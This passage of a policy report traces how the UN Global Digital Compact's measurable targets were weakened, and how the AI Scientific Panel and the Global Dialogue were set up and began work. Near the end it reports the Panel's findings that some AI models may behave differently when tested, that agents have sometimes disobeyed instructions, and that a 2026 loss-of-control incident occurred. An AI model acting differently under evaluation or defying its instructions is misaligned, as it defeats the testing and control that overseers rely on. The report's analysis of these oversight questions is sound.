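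Eneström agreed with Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, that implementation would be the challenge. She said that what governments did for their own citizens would be key, and that the Compact should not be a document they agree to and "put on the bookshelves". She trusted ITU and other UN organisations to push it forward.

### The measurable commitments

Francesco Lapenta, an academic in the audience, had compared the drafts and asked what the co-facilitators regretted losing. Milambo named a dashboard for tracking progress. Eneström said they had at first been "very keen to have really concrete commitments" that were measurable, but had to let some of these go. She was still proud that they had kept the ambition.

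The drafts bear her out on the loss, which was bigger than "some" suggests.

| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of basic broadband | Below 2 percent of average income for the poorest 40 percent | "accessible to the widest section of the population" |
| Internet speed | At least 10 Mb/s for everyone | "sufficient speeds" for "meaningful use" |
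| Basic digital skills | 80 percent of women and men | "as many as possible" |
| Intermediate or advanced digital skills | At least 60 percent | No figure |
| Digital equipment | "carbon neutral" | "sustainably designed" |
| Funding for development data | Up by 50 percent | "scale up predictable financing" |
| Data for monitoring the development goals | Up by 50 percent | Up by 50 percent |

Only the last of these figures remained. The others became statements that no one could test. In 2030 a statistician could have checked whether 80 percent of people in a country had basic digital skills, but almost any result would satisfy "as many as possible". No government has publicly explained why it wanted the numbers removed.

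Milambo's dashboard was probably the online portal in the zero draft, through which governments would have reported their progress every year. Under the same draft, the Secretary-General was to provide an "implementation map" identifying possible targets with dates. The adopted text includes the map but not the portal or the dated targets. The high-level review, planned for every two years, became a single meeting.

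Eneström was right that some measurable commitments remained. States still promised to connect every school to the internet by 2030, and added hospitals, which were not in the April draft. They also kept the aim of connecting the 2.6 billion people who were offline. None of these commitments is about AI. The AI section had contained two figures, the size of the fund and the frequency of the panel's reports (every six months), but both were gone by July, so it is hard to agree that the ambition survived in that part of the text.

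### "Human control" and "human oversight"

Chloe Schwenke, an ethicist, asked how human moral judgement would stay part of AI development. Eneström answered that ethics and the human dimension were "really key", and that "human control over artificial intelligence is in the document". She added that the issue extended beyond the Compact to military uses and other parts of the Pact for the Future.

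The Compact refers to human oversight three times: in the introduction, in a principle on responsible technology, and in the fourth aim of Objective 5. Guterres had called for human control of AI in his 2023 policy brief, but states settled on oversight, and the words "human control" do not appear in the Compact.

Oversight and control can mean different things. If a company lets an AI system carry out thousands of transactions an hour and an employee reads a sample of the records the next day, the company could reasonably call that oversight. It would be control only if someone could stop or redirect the system in time to affect the outcome. People often use the two terms loosely, and Eneström was answering a question on a panel, so she may have meant the same thing by both. The Compact doesn't define oversight or set a test for whether it is "robust", and states promised only to "promote"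 it. Her statement fairly describes the general intention, but it makes the text sound stronger than it is.

Eneström has made no known statement about catastrophic risk from AI or loss of control over it, and none about AI at all in 2025 or 2026. Her recent press coverage concerns other work. For example, *Sweden, SA bring youth voices into climate, health policy talks* (Smith, 2026) covers an event on climate change, gender equality and reproductive health that her embassy held with a South African university.

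### Sweden's position

Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, spoke for the government in New York that week. In *Keynote Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Ebba Busch at UN Action Days* (Busch, 2024), delivered on 21 September, she said that AI could do both good and harm and that countries needed common norms to guide it. She said countries should also "limit its proliferation into areas of use" that might threaten common security. This goes further than anything Eneström said about danger, and further than the Compact, which sets no such limits. Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024) has a transcript of the speech as delivered, which includes a personal passage Busch added on children's safety online.

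Eneström praised the Global Dialogue in particular and said that it would engage governments and stakeholders "in developing standards", a task the Compact does not give it. She was more cautious about the Scientific Panel, which she said "could offer valuable guidance".

Her most surprising claim was that the Compact "encourages the establishment of a Global Fund on AI". At the summit the next day, she listed a "Capacity Building Fund" among the AI initiatives that Sweden was advocating through the Compact, according to *Sweden*, an article from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The Government of Sweden's *World's first framework for digital governance adopted by UN* also lists a capacity-building fund among the Compact's proposals. But states had only asked Guterres for financing options that took the idea of a fund into account, and had not agreed to set one up.

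Sweden is also a member of the European Union, which had said in July that it did not understand what an AI fund would add. Busch did not explain why Sweden's position differed. Sweden may have been more supportive of the idea than the EU as a whole, or the government may have found it easier to support a fund once the Compact no longer created one.

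## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025 and 2026

Eneström had left New York by the time governments began to design the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and she has no known part in what followed. Costa Rica and Spain took over as co-facilitators. In January 2025 they opened talks on how the two bodies would work. They issued a paper of possible elements on 28 February, a zero draft on 19 March and four revisions between May and July, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. (CADE is a civil-society project on digital policy.)

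### The negotiation of 2025

Sweden gave its views early, in a joint statement with Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway. Andrés Jato, the Swedish foreign ministry's ambassador for cyber and digital affairs, delivered it on 19 February (Permanent Representation of Sweden to the UN, *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025). The five governments wanted the Panel to produce an assessment about once a year and make no policy recommendations. They did not want the Dialogue to produce negotiated outcomes, but they wanted its participants to use the Panel's findings, which is close to the condition Eneström had set at the Carnegie Council.

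The hardest dispute was over how far governments could steer the scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but he describes the dilemma fairly. In the UN's climate panel, governments help set the questions and approve the summaries, which makes the results hard for them to disown. But their involvement also means that each round of reports takes six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI.

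In Rev.1, on 15 May, the co-facilitators tried to satisfy both sides by proposing a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. As CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains, the Plenary would also elect ten members of an Independent Appointment Committee from states' nominees. The Secretary-General would pick ten more, and the committee would choose the Panel.

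The adopted text includes neither the Plenary nor the committee. The only remnant of the Plenary is the ordinary General Assembly's right to question the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year. No public explanation for the Plenary's removal is known.

The 4 June draft, Rev.2, satisfied few people. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, called it "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) because it gave governments more control over appointments and stakeholders a smaller part in the Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China refused to support the draft. They wanted more help for developing countries and insisted on the primacy of governments, so a change that pleased one side would probably have annoyed the other.

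Global Partners Digital also wanted formal links to the UN human rights office and to the reviews in which states examine each other's human rights records, but it did not get them. The final text lists human rights as one of seven topics for the Dialogue and does not mention them in the Panel's mandate.

The group also worried about the limit to non-military AI, since many systems have both civilian and military uses. In the UN (2025) text of Rev.2, the limit appeared only in a description of the Compact. Three weeks later the co-facilitators applied it to the new resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In the same draft they barred UN staff from the Panel and capped each nationality at two members. The cap is missing from the UN text of Rev.4 but returned in August, along with a new promise to give "due consideration"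 to governments' nominees.

The last major dispute was whether the Global Dialogue should end in an agreed text on AI governance. Rev.3 provided for a separate General Assembly resolution and Rev.4 for a negotiated declaration. The final version provides only for consultations on "common understandings", which could be little more than a list of topics. The Nordic governments got most of what they had asked for on this point.

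The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the UN account of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities. Denmark, for the European Union, welcomed the consensus. The United States called for a vote on a different resolution that morning but not on this one.

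### How the two bodies work

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for the Scientific Panel. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and, once appointed, keep the disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

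The Panel summarises existing research, rather than doing its own, in one annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also issue shorter thematic briefs. Presenting the report at the Dialogue provides part of the link to policy that the Compact lacked, though governments do not have to respond to the report.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this reduces the summary's political weight. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, also run the consultations on common understandings.

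The Assembly gave neither body its own budget. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources", and outside donors may contribute if they do so publicly.

### The vote on the members

Guterres opened the call for Scientific Panel candidates in September 2025, and world leaders launched the Global Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September. More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applicants, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The General Assembly would normally approve such a list of nominees without a vote, but the United States requested one on 12 February 2026.

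The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", the UN record shows. She said the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

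The American objection is weak as a description of the Panel's powers, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and the resolution forbids it even to prescribe policy. The objection makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN become a place where governments discuss AI rules at all.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Oweke raises a similar concern about companies, since four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. He doubts that the Panel can stay independent of these firms, although independence from corporate influence was one of the few aims that nearly all governments had shared in the negotiation.

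At the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres answered by calling the Panel the first "fully independent" global scientific body on AI. The open call, the outside review and the disclosure rules partly support him. But governments could put forward candidates and had the final vote, and the resolution does not say how members should settle disagreements or approve a text. Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on such procedures and publish them, which would have answered the critics better than another assurance of independence.

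The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the maximum allowed. Finland has the only Nordic member, and Sweden has none.

### What the Panel has published

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, which is fast for a body of this kind. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. Policymakers also face a dilemma, because if they wait for clear evidence, they may be too late to act on it.

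Much of the report explains why the evidence is so poor. AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results the companies choose to share. Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and in some cases they already have not.

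The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers build and test models in only a small fraction of them. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Countries that rent foreign systems may therefore gain access to AI while losing control over how well it fits local needs.

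The findings on jobs are more mixed. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs refused to make recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This position is hard to maintain. In the section on unequal access, the Panel says that the global fund Guterres proposed "may help", which is a mild view on a question that had divided states since 2024.

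The report's definition of AI is also open to question. The Panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and stresses that modern ones learn from data. This description fits chatbots and agents better than older software that applies fixed rules, for example to decide who receives a welfare payment, though such software can also do harm. In its defence, the Panel calls AI "a moving target" in the same passage and says that its main topic is general-purpose systems. States had removed common definitions from the Panel's tasks in 2024, so this is a non-binding working definition.

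A more practical criticism is duplication. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out five months earlier. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed policy forum in July where participants saw issues common to both reports, including biological risks, disruption of work and gaps in testing. According to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), diplomats at a February meeting had already warned against duplicating existing forums.

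The Panel replies that other assessments are narrower in geography or subject, or lack continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body with this job. Its claim about continuity is weak against the Safety Report, which is also a series. Scope is a better argument, because the Panel covers farming, schools and culture as well as safety, and it reports to a meeting that every government can attend. An essay from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai defends the report by arguing that experts from many countries agreed on core issues in a very short time and produced a template that others can revise.

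On 21 September the Panel published a thematic brief on AI agents, which examined an incident at OpenAI that summer. The Panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that ending one such incident does not show that people can reliably keep more capable agents under control.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel blamed the model for a company's failure of oversight. They say the Panel favoured technical remedies over legal liability and attributed motives to software, for instance by writing that agents "willingly" took a risk. They also criticise the Panel's lack of openness.

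They have a point about the emphasis and the vocabulary. But the Panel explained in the brief that it used words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour. It also discussed liability, saying that causation and reasonable care would be hard to establish for advanced AI. Its press release named neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, so the Panel did not excuse the company.

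In the brief, the Panel also tested the non-military limit by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's term for states protecting one another from threats to peace. Two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

A second brief, on capacity-building, followed on 22 November. The Panel advised that a country can rent existing models, adapt open ones or make small systems for particular tasks, and does not need to build the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel considered data the most reusable investment and the one that currently gets the least money.

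### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), has higher figures. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This is hard to take literally, since the Group of 77 had been negotiating about AI for its members for three years, but many of the 111 had probably never sent their own delegation to a meeting on the subject.

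Over two days, delegates discussed AI's social and economic effects, unequal access, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities. He also proposed a pledge on children's safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

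The preparations had already shown where people disagreed. The co-chairs received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for funding and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), much as the Group of 77 had done during the Compact talks.

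The resolution did not allow the Dialogue to make binding decisions. The Dialogue produced the co-chairs' summary, which records calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries and for the protection of human rights and children. At the policy forum in July, several participants thought the meeting had given governments in the global South their first real chance to shape the debate. Others found it abstract and saw no clear path forward. Later in July, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which may soon compete with the UN.

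### The Compact's other promises and the 2027 review

Guterres presented his report on voluntary financing options to the public during the Assembly session that opened in September 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. States have not created a fund. In November 2026 Guterres was still proposing one, now called the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

No findings from the working group on data governance have come to light.

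The Compact's high-level review will take place in the session that opens in September 2027. Before the review, the Panel has to produce its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the co-chairs of that Dialogue have to reach common understandings. At the review, states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution sets a time and place for the Dialogue only in 2026 and 2027.

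### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI. He wanted them to develop it within a year and set up credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's own call was more modest and asked states to "begin discussions", according to a UN News report in allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures.

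The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states must use the Panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation, including common baselines for the most advanced systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Neither body has the power to do so, because the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue can pass on only what governments are willing to call a common understanding. The United States, where companies build many of those systems, had voted against appointing the Panel's members in February and called both bodies an overreach. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline, which falls about two months after the review session opens.
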